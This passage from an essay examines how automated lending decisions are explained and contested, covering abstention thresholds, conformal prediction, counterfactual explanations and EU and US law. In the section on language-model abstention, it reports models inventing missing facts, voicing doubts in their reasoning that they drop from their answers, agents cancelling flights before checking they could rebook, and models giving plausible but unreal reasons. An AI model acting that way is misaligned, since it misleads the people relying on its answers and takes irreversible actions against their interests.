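| Refuse | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Refer to a human | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The lender minimizes its own costs by refusing her automatically, since referral would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.15. Whether this principle protects her therefore depends on whose losses count. If she would have repaid, she loses a loan she should have had, and the lender's costs don't include that loss. NIST leaves the confidence threshold to whoever builds the system.

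### Unfamiliar cases

A confidence score can be most misleading when a case is unlike anything in the model's training data. A classifier that can only choose among bird species must divide its confidence among them, so it may assign an apple to one species with near certainty. The lender's model has the same weakness. If it was trained only on salaried applicants, it will give a self-employed applicant with adequate income and low debt a score of 0.90, because its only inputs are income and debt. Under Chow's rule, the lender would approve her. The lender needs a separate check on whether the case belongs to the population the model was built for, and that check has to use facts the model doesn't use.

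A threshold that works on one kind of data may also fail on another. Moon (*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, 2026) adjusted the confidence scores of small language models on one set of trivia questions and let the models answer only when the score passed a cut-off. On a different set of questions, with a cut-off of 0.75, this worked less well than telling the models they could abstain.

*Conformal prediction* sets a cut-off that comes with a guarantee, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. Suppose the lender has 99 past applicants with known outcomes who were not in the model's training data. For each one, it calculates the surprise of the actual outcome, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The lender uses the 90th smallest surprise as its cut-off. For a new applicant, it lists every outcome whose surprise is no higher than the cut-off. The lender decides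 the case if the list contains exactly one outcome and refers it otherwise. The list is guaranteed to include the true outcome at least 90% of the time. This guarantee requires the new applicant and the 99 to be *exchangeable*, meaning that all orders of the 100 people are equally likely, as they would be if the lender had drawn everyone at random from one population. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common and the lender's scores are right, the cut-off will almost certainly be 0.60. For the refused applicant, repaying has a surprise of 0.40 and defaulting has a surprise of 0.60, so both are on her list and the lender refers her case.

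The 90% is an average over everyone, including people whose lists cannot be wrong because they contain both outcomes. If 500 of 1,000 applicants have such lists, all 100 permitted errors could fall among the other 500, and the lender would be wrong about a fifth of the people it decided on. The condition is also hard to meet in lending, because the lender knows the outcomes only of people it approved, who are not a random sample of applicants. A recession would break the condition too.

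### Who is referred, and to whom

Abstention can make decisions more accurate on average but less accurate for some people. Jones and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that this can go unnoticed unless someone checks each group separately. The invented figures below show how it can happen. In both groups, the system refers the cases it is least confident about.

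| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions without referral | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 (13%) |
| People referred | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions among the rest | 10 (1.4%) | 35 (50%) | 45 (5.6%) |

The system has learned patterns that hold for the larger group, so its mistakes there tend to be in cases it is unsure of. In the smaller group, it confidently misapplies the same patterns, and it would have judged most of the people it refers to a human correctly. Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well when a model is equally accurate for each group before it declines any cases. They left open how to measure the drawbacks of abstention, which matter if one group has to wait for a human more often than another.

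Referral also helps only if the human does better than the system would. The cost c must include both the clerk's time and her mistakes. If errors cost the same and her time costs 0.05, she can misjudge 15% of the referred applicants before c exceeds 0.20. But if she is rushed and sees only the two facts the model used, she can expect to misjudge at least 40% of applicants who score 0.60. Referring them then costs 0.45, which is worse than approving them all. She needs information the model lacked, such as a recent bank statement, and time to read it. With cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.80, three of the lender's four kinds of applicant would be referred to her.

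### Do language models abstain when they should?

A language model will write a decision about almost any file it receives, so a lender that used one would depend heavily on its ability to decline to decide. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, the model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog and is told the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on medical questions with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

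Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. Their chains of thought sometimes contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it can't.

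Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, blame hallucinations on the way developers score models. Most tests give nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 75%, which is Chow's rule in another form. They tested this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four would have scored higher by never answering.

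A high rate of abstention may have little to do with confidence. Moon told 12 versions of small open models to answer only above a stated confidence threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the threshold.

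Newer and larger models vary widely. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight such models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. One version of each question listed the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The models could abstain on either version.

| Model | Abstained with the right answer listed | Abstained with it removed |
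|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the middle column as false, which seems too harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer should decline even if the right answer is listed. Their figures imply that when the right answer was listed, Astra was right about 92% of the times it chose an answer, and Sol about 58%. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.20, the average penalty per question is about 0.16 for Astra, which is cautious, and 0.42 for Sol, which guesses. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and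 no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so small differences between models mean little.

Declining is harder for an agent, which may act before it discovers a problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office-style tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, which made it right to act in one and to stop in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. A model that always acted or always stopped would score zero. Some agents cancelled a flight before finding that they could not rebook it. Similarly, a lending agent could send a refusal before noticing that a bank statement was missing.

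Progress has been fast on plain factual questions. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, introduced a difficult quiz that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise abstention. The best models then scored barely above zero. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong. It still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right, while two Gemini 4 models did so for only 4% of theirs. But quiz questions have known answers, whereas nobody knows yet whether a loan applicant will repay. A model that has learned to abstain when it lacks a fact may therefore still be overconfident about the applicant.

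### What the applicant gains

Knowledge limits can prevent some bad decisions even if nobody understands how the network produces its scores. The lender could refer every application scoring between 0.20 and 0.80 to the clerk, who might then discover that the applicant had paid off her debt. Making the lender's letter clearer or more accurate would not provide this benefit.

However, referral gives the applicant no reasons. If she received a letter saying that her application needed a manual review, she would learn only that the system was unsure. If the clerk then refused her, she would need the clerk's reasons. An applicant whom the network confidently refuses because of an out-of-date entry is worse off, since the lender never refers her case and this principle would not help her find the mistake.

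## Does an explanation let a person challenge or change a decision?

A refused applicant can change her circumstances and apply again, which depends on *recourse*, the ability to get a better decision in future. Or she can argue that the lender should have approved her, which depends on *contestability*, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. The letter telling her that her recorded debt lowered her score from 0.90 to 0.60 seems to help with both. She learns what to pay off if she is still in debt, or which entry to dispute if she isn't.

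### Searching for the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving one to everyone who receives an automated decision. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

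To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for the altered file x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual file, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, and y′ is the score she needs. The squared term penalises missing that score, and d, the distance between the two files, penalises straying from her real circumstances. The search increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. Training a network involves a similar search, but this one adjusts the data and keeps the weights fixed.

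The search may use the network's weights, so "without opening the black box" means only that the applicant does not have to understand the network. The explanation she reads is about her income.

### What counts as nearest

Somebody has to choose the distance d, and the choice can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. When they measured distance by adding up the squared changes without rescaling them, the search raised one student's exam score only from 18.3 to 20.6 but her grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4.

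They recommend dividing the change in each fact by that fact's typical spread in the data, then adding up the results. This usually produces explanations that change only a few facts. For the same student, this method raised her exam score to 34.9 and left her grades unchanged. For both black students in the sample, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts that affect the score.

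Looking for the nearest alternative is itself a choice. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies several types of counterfactual, some about a single case and some about the whole model, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce the same type.

### From the letter to her life

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that a scale based on the data may have little to do with how hard a change would be for the applicant. In their example, one lender's data make $5,000 of annual income equivalent to a year of employment, while a competitor's data make it $10,000. Suppose both lenders would approve an applicant if she earned $7,000 more or had worked for one more year. The first lender would count the raise as 1.4 years and tell her to stay in her job for another year.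 The second would count it as 0.7 years and tell her to earn more. Neither lender knows whether she has just received a better job offer, which could make the raise easier for her than another year of work.

Acting on a letter can also change facts it doesn't mention. If she takes a better-paid job, her length of employment falls to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so she could do too much of what the letter recommends. The lender may also have retrained its model by the time she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could agree by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set period. This would protect the applicant, but the lender would bear the risk if a recession had made such loans less safe.

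Barocas and colleagues also worry about the power that lenders gain by choosing what to disclose. A lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for its most profitable loan, and she might never learn that a different change would get her a lower interest rate. To give better advice, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, which would invade her privacy. The researchers recommend that lenders disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

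### When is a decision wrong?

Advice about recourse treats the refusal as correct and tells the applicant how to get a different decision, so it has to concern facts she can change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a challenge often concerns facts she cannot change, such as her race, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. The lender may also not want to help her find its mistakes.

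To challenge a refusal, an applicant needs a standard for calling it wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) supplies one by distinguishing three decisions about the same person. The last column of the table applies this distinction to an applicant who has repaid her debt but whose file still shows the debt.

| Decision | Approve if | Applicant with an outdated file |
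|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | she would repay | Nobody knows yet |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | Approve, if 0.90 is her true chance |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | Refuse, at 0.60 |

Here x stands for her true facts and x̃ for the recorded ones. The true chance that people with facts x repay is p(x), p̂ is the model's estimate of that chance, and τ is the lender's threshold. A decision is "normatively correct" if it fits the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that aim is good. An epistemically correct decision can still be normatively incorrect, as when the lender refuses someone whose true chance of repaying is 0.60 and who would have repaid.

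A decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from the normatively correct one, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Freiesleben and colleagues also define two weaker conditions. A decision is *somewhere contestable* if the model makes an epistemically incorrect decision about some possible applicant with a similar file. The model is *somewhere inaccurate* if its estimate for such an applicant is wrong, even if the right estimate would lead to the same decision. Most models make errors somewhere, so neither weaker condition is enough to overturn a particular refusal.

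### Why explanations reveal only an error nearby

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to judge whether a model's rules, once explained, are justified. They find this unsatisfactory because people value machine learning partly for finding patterns that defy intuition. An applicant may understand a rule and still not see why anyone should use it. Selbst and Barocas recommend explaining how developers built the model as well as what it does.

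Freiesleben and colleagues asked what an explanation could prove even if the person's intuitions were right. They trained a decision tree on records of 1,000 German loan applicants. It refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 38 more. This conflicts with two sensible intuitions, that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision and that asking for more money should not help. The researchers picked the most extreme case they could find, and the tree performed poorly, with 68% accuracy on data in which 70% of applicants were good risks. Still, the applicant would have good reason to suspect a mistake.

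Their proof shows what follows from the first of these conflicts, between two nearly identical applicants:

1. Assume the intuition is right, so the epistemically correct decision is the same for both applicants.
2. The model refuses one and approves the other.
3. If both deserve approval, the model is wrong about the refused applicant. If both deserve refusal, it is wrong about the approved one.
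4. Either way, it is wrong about somebody in the neighbourhood, so the decision is somewhere contestable.

The proof does not show which decision was wrong. Suppose the model's only input is each applicant's true chance of repaying, and the approval threshold is 0.50. The model doubles that chance for anyone below 0.50. A person at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while a person at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The refused person has found a real inconsistency, but the lender should have refused both.

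LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, can prove even less. It may show that the decision model's estimate falls as a fact about the person improves. If the fit is close enough and the person is right that the estimate should rise, the decision model's estimates must be wrong somewhere, but all its decisions nearby may still be correct. In the researchers' example, the estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.70 as the true chance rises from 0.55 to 0.65, but the model correctly approves all these people because both numbers stay above the 0.50 threshold. Another tool, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision. If those conditions overlap enough with facts that should guarantee the opposite decision, the model must be wrong about someone in the overlap, though not necessarily the person asking.

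These results limit what an explanation can prove, but an explanation may still give someone a reason to investigate. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and a refusal that depends on borrowing 38 more seems enough for a review. The results also concern mistakes about repayment, not discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learned that she would have got an interview had she been white, Huang and Grote think this counterfactual alone could be grounds for a challenge, without her having to show that the model had misjudged her ability.

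### Evidence that can justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by the lender's own standards, can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is an error in the applicant's record, such as a debt she has already repaid. The letter accurately reports the debt on her record, but correcting the entry raises her score to 0.90, so the refusal is wrong. The lender could defend the refusal only by denying that its model is right about people with low debt, but it relies on the model to approve those people. She needs to see her file, prove that she repaid the debt, and have someone run the model again.

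But suppose she does have high debt, as the record says, and the model misjudges people like her. Perhaps it estimates that 60 in 100 people with adequate income and high debt would repay, when 85 would. By its own threshold, the lender should approve her. The formula, the score and the letter about her debt all describe the model accurately, but no explanation of the model reveals this mistake. Finding it requires comparing the model's estimates with what people actually do, and the lender has no repayment records for people it refused.

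*Predictive multiplicity*, in which equally good models disagree about a person, can reveal some of these mistakes. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting weights, and they all perform about equally well. Sixty refuse the applicant and 40 approve her. Either 40 or 60 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision is epistemically correct. A model produced by this process therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her, assuming her file is accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues think the lender should tell her about the disagreement.

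This shows that her refusal depended partly on chance, which is a good reason to review it but a weaker reason to approve her. The guaranteed chance of error can never exceed 50%, and most of the models in this example agree with the refusal. Even if all 100 models refused her, that would not prove she deserved it, because they learned from the same data and could share the same mistake.

The remaining kind is *overruling evidence*, meaning facts the model never considered that would change the decision. A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The loan applicant might show that she has paid her rent on time for ten years. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that giving an ideal model more facts does not, on average, increase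 the number of wrong decisions it makes.

That proof works for a threshold of 0.50, but not in general for the lender's threshold of 0.80. If everyone in a group has an 85% chance of repaying, the lender approves them all and is wrong about 15% of them. If new facts split the group into halves with chances of 95% and 75%, the lender refuses the second half and is wrong about 40% of the whole group. But if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer, as the threshold implies, the expected cost of the lender's mistakes falls from 60 to 47.5 units per 100 applicants. The lender therefore has a good reason to consider new evidence, though doing so may not reduce the number of wrong decisions.

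An explanation can help a person challenge a decision by showing what evidence to bring. If the model has no input for that evidence, such as rent payments, someone has to judge how much it matters. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have done so if he ate meat. The model has presumably picked up a link between vegan diets and iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The explanation gives him a reason to raise his diagnosis, if he knows enough medicine to make the connection, but it doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong.

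### Letting people query the model

Wachter and colleagues suggested that counterfactuals could help people find errors in large files by pointing to the entries that mattered. Huang and Grote are more doubtful. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her, through a clerical error, an outdated record or a faulty formula. A counterfactual would reveal the error if it gave a required ratio that she already meets. But the nearest counterfactual might concern her length of employment instead, which would tell her nothing about the error. The lender's two-fact model avoids this problem only because changing the debt entry is the only way to turn the refusal into an approval. For most data errors, Huang and Grote recommend the simpler step of asking applicants to check their records.

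Discrimination can also be hard to find with counterfactual explanations. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with an otherwise identical application. With three such characteristics, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer that chose which counterfactual to send could easily leave out the one that showed discrimination.

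Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose a limited number of changes to their files and test them. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access. The applicant could enter her true debt and see the score of 0.90, without waiting for the lender to pick the right explanation. These tests would not reveal that a model misjudges people like her, since they only show what the model does.

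The limit on queries protects other people's data and the lender's secrets, but it is hard to set. If a model simply adds up 20 weighted inputs, someone can reconstruct it with 21 well-chosen queries that return exact scores. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less, but applicants could still pool their answers. People could also use what they learned to game the model, and Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people are better placed to do so. A strict limit would reduce these risks but give an applicant fewer chances to find the mistake.

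Many people would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who understand the law, the statistics and the type of decision, and so would know which questions to ask, as a doctor does about a headache. This would probably help most in complicated cases, but paying case workers removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals, which was that a computer could produce them cheaply. A lender could start by showing every refused applicant her file and letting her test corrections to it, and pay for a case worker only when that did not settle the matter.

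There is little evidence on how much such access would achieve. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a similar right and examines 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and does not claim that access caused the wins. The coding also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because in borderline cases Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such claimants probably had stronger cases anyway.

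In six of the cases, the claimants had full access and still lost, because US law shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Evidence can also be useless in the situations Stewart lists, where nobody will review a decision, reviews follow no clear standard, or a successful challenge leads to no correction. Even if a query shows the applicant a score of 0.90, she still needs someone at the lender who must review her proof of repayment and can approve the loan.

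## What do laws on explanation give the person affected?

Unlike NIST's principles, the law is binding on lenders. In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of a preamble that guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. As Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, some scholars found only a limited right to be informed, and others a full right to an explanation. Under the limited right, the lender could tell the refused applicant that it scores everyone on income and debt, while under the full right it would have to tell her that it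 refused the loan because of her recorded debt.

The GDPR's special rules cover decisions "based solely on automated processing". Since the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, they also cover a credit agency's score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A refused applicant can then question the agency, which knows how it calculated the score.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the dispute about explanation in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

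In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score. The ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing more. Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already done its duty, so CK went back to court.

The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. Like the false letter about low income, the agency's answer apparently did not describe the real decision.

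A court-appointed expert concluded that the agency should disclose the data it had used about her, its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the agency disclosed.

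### What the court required

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result. However complex the system is, the company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must be able to understand how the company used it.

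Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because a person could not easily follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

EU law requires explanations to be both meaningful and accurate. Of the four letters the lender might send its applicant, the one about her debt would probably meet this standard. The letter about low income would fail because that was not the lender's reason, and the letter about the threshold would fail because it mentions none of her data. The letter with the full formula would help only someone who can read algebra.

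The judgment gives CK a right to a true explanation, but does not guarantee a way to check whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether a person must be able to verify the explanation, since otherwise a company could send her anything. The CJEU did not require this. It ordered the agency to explain why the two results differed, and noted that people can check their own data under a separate right of access.

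The separate right is probably more useful to the applicant whose file is out of date, because it lets her see the debt entry. The GDPR also lets her have the entry corrected, and she doesn't need to understand the model to do either.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law supported this defence, since it generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores the expert wanted listed.

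This stops a company from deciding for itself that its secrets outweigh CK's rights. But companies can still hope to keep their formulas private, especially because the court thinks a formula makes a poor explanation. Even if the formula is useless to CK, an expert acting for her may need it to check the agency's account.

### Applying the judgment

Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers, warning that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, that the information must concern the individual's own case, and that companies could face fines.

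Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 to what appears to be a different person's complaint. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a credit agency had answered a request in 2018 with three pages and denied making any automated decisions. It emerged only during the court case that the agency had sent companies a score of 2.02 for this person, which meant "very good creditworthiness". The agency claimed trade secrecy but did not specify what was secret or give the court the material to assess. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedure it had actually applied.

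A German court has since specified what an individual explanation should contain. The claimant, whose case had led to the SCHUFA ruling, had applied for a loan of 5,000 euros in 2018, PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA held no record of missed payments. In late 2025, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA must tell her which data it used, rank the data by influence, explain how changes to the data would alter her score, and say why 85.96% counted as risky. SCHUFA may keep its formula secret, but abstract or general information is not enough, according to a summary of the court's press release by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce.

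The duty to rank the data is hard to fulfil because the order can depend on whom the company compares the person with. A ranking means little unless the company states that comparison. The duty to explain how changes would affect the score is easier to fulfil and to check.

### Who can claim an explanation?

The right still depends on showing that an automated decision took place, and German courts have differed on how hard that should be. In April 2025, the regional court LG München II (2025) held that a company need not explain its scoring logic if there was no automated decision as the GDPR defines it. It also allowed the company to rely on trade secrecy. Later that month, the court in Bayreuth made claims easier to prove by presuming that a business that pays for an agency's scores relies heavily on them, unless someone shows otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung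 im Einzelfall*, 2025). The presumption matters because an applicant rarely knows how the lender used her score.

A lender could also avoid the GDPR's definition by having a clerk use the score to make a genuine decision. Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers many of these cases because, as Górski points out, automated processing of personal data only has to be "involved" in the credit assessment. Consumers can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, state their view, and request a review. Article 18(3) also requires lenders to assess them on relevant and accurate information. NIST's principles don't cover the quality of the input.

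Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring. It could be more useful to a job applicant if a manager rejected her after reading a score and the GDPR's definition did not cover the decision.

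### Rules outside the EU

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added new rules on automated decisions, Articles 22A to 22D, to the UK's version of the GDPR. For significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, organisations must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. "Information about" a decision could be much less than the reasons for it. The UK has kept the separate right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but its courts may take account of the CJEU's 2025 judgment and do not have to follow it.

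US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A letter saying only that she fell short of a qualifying score would be unlawful. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan.

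The commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. This is the same choice of baseline that changed the refused applicant's SHAP values.

In 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statute and Regulation B remain in force. A lender must therefore still be able to identify why its network refused someone, but it now has less official guidance on how to do so.

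California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated technology that makes significant decisions, and businesses must comply from January 2027. A person will be able to ask a business what logic it applied to her data and what outcome that produced. These rules will probably help job applicants and tenants more than borrowers, because California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers.

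| Rule | Decisions covered | Must it be understandable? | Must it be accurate? | Can she contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, including scores that lenders rely on heavily | Yes | Yes, it must describe what the company "actually applied" | Usually, under Article 22 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of certain high-risk systems | Yes | Not stated separately | Not under this article |
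| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments involving automated processing | Yes | Not stated separately | She can request a review |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant and solely automated | Not stated separately | Not stated separately | Yes |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, however made | Reasons must be specific | Yes, they must be the actual reasons | Not under this rule |

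Even where a law doesn't say that an explanation must be accurate, a court would probably require it to be, as the CJEU did with "meaningful information". None of these rights entitles the applicant to have a system abstain when it can't handle a case reliably, as NIST's knowledge limits principle would require. The AI Act comes closest, but the developer of a system owes the relevant duties to the organisation using it. These duties are meant to help that organisation interpret the output, and the applicant cannot invoke them to have her case referred to a clerk.

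### Explanation or justification?

Górski thinks that even a properly enforced right to technical explanation would disappoint consumers. Most explanation methods are made for developers who want to improve a model, and a company that passes their output on to customers may formally comply with the law without telling them anything they can use. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". In studies Górski cites, including some of Górski's own, lawyers who saw the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP were unsure how to interpret it, and tax lawyers found such explanations quite unlike the arguments they work with. Loan applicants would probably struggle at least as much.

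The alternative is a justification, which gives the reasons that support a conclusion rather than an account of how someone arrived at it. Górski borrows this distinction from the philosophy of science. A judge must set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them to the outcome, but she doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain. If she relies on an expert, she can't just write that the expert has decided. A lender that relies on a credit agency should likewise explain why the data were relevant and how the score fitted into its decision.

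Under the US rule, a lender can truthfully give a refused applicant the age of her car as a reason without explaining why it should matter. If the lender also had to defend the reason, she could challenge that defence.

But a good justification can misstate how the decision was made. If the lender's network had refused her because of her religion, the lender could still justify the refusal convincingly by citing her high debt. Judges can also give reasons other than their real ones, but a higher court can overturn a judgment if the stated reasons don't support the outcome. A lender's reasons aren't reviewed this way unless the law provides for it.

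Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such rules could catch a letter that misstated the applicant's income or cited a policy the lender doesn't have. They would not catch a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, and researchers keep finding that these models give such reasons. In the paper's abstract, Górski asks for legal justification in addition to technical explanation, which is more convincing. The words "actually applied" protect the applicant against invented reasons, and a duty to justify the decision would also protect her against bad ones.

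### Do the duties work?

The best evidence that laws on explanation do something for the person affected is that regulators have begun to fine companies for poor explanations, rather than only for wrong decisions. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros. According to the regulator's announcement, HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. When they asked why, it sent them boilerplate, as datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports. Berlin's regulator had earlier fined a bank 300,000 euros for failing to explain why it had refused a customer a credit card. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* quotes the Berlin commissioner as saying that companies must justify automated decisions "in a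 valid and comprehensible manner".

Regulators can also stop the scoring itself. datenschutz notizen describes a case in which an Austrian energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute, using a score from the agency KSV1870. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions of this kind only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The Austrian authority accepted that the supplier's screening was necessary for a contract, but KSV1870 had no contract with the customer and met none of the other conditions. The authority therefore prohibited KSV1870 from scoring that customer for automated decisions without consent. According to noyb, the privacy group that brought the complaint, the companies must also explain the decisions already made.

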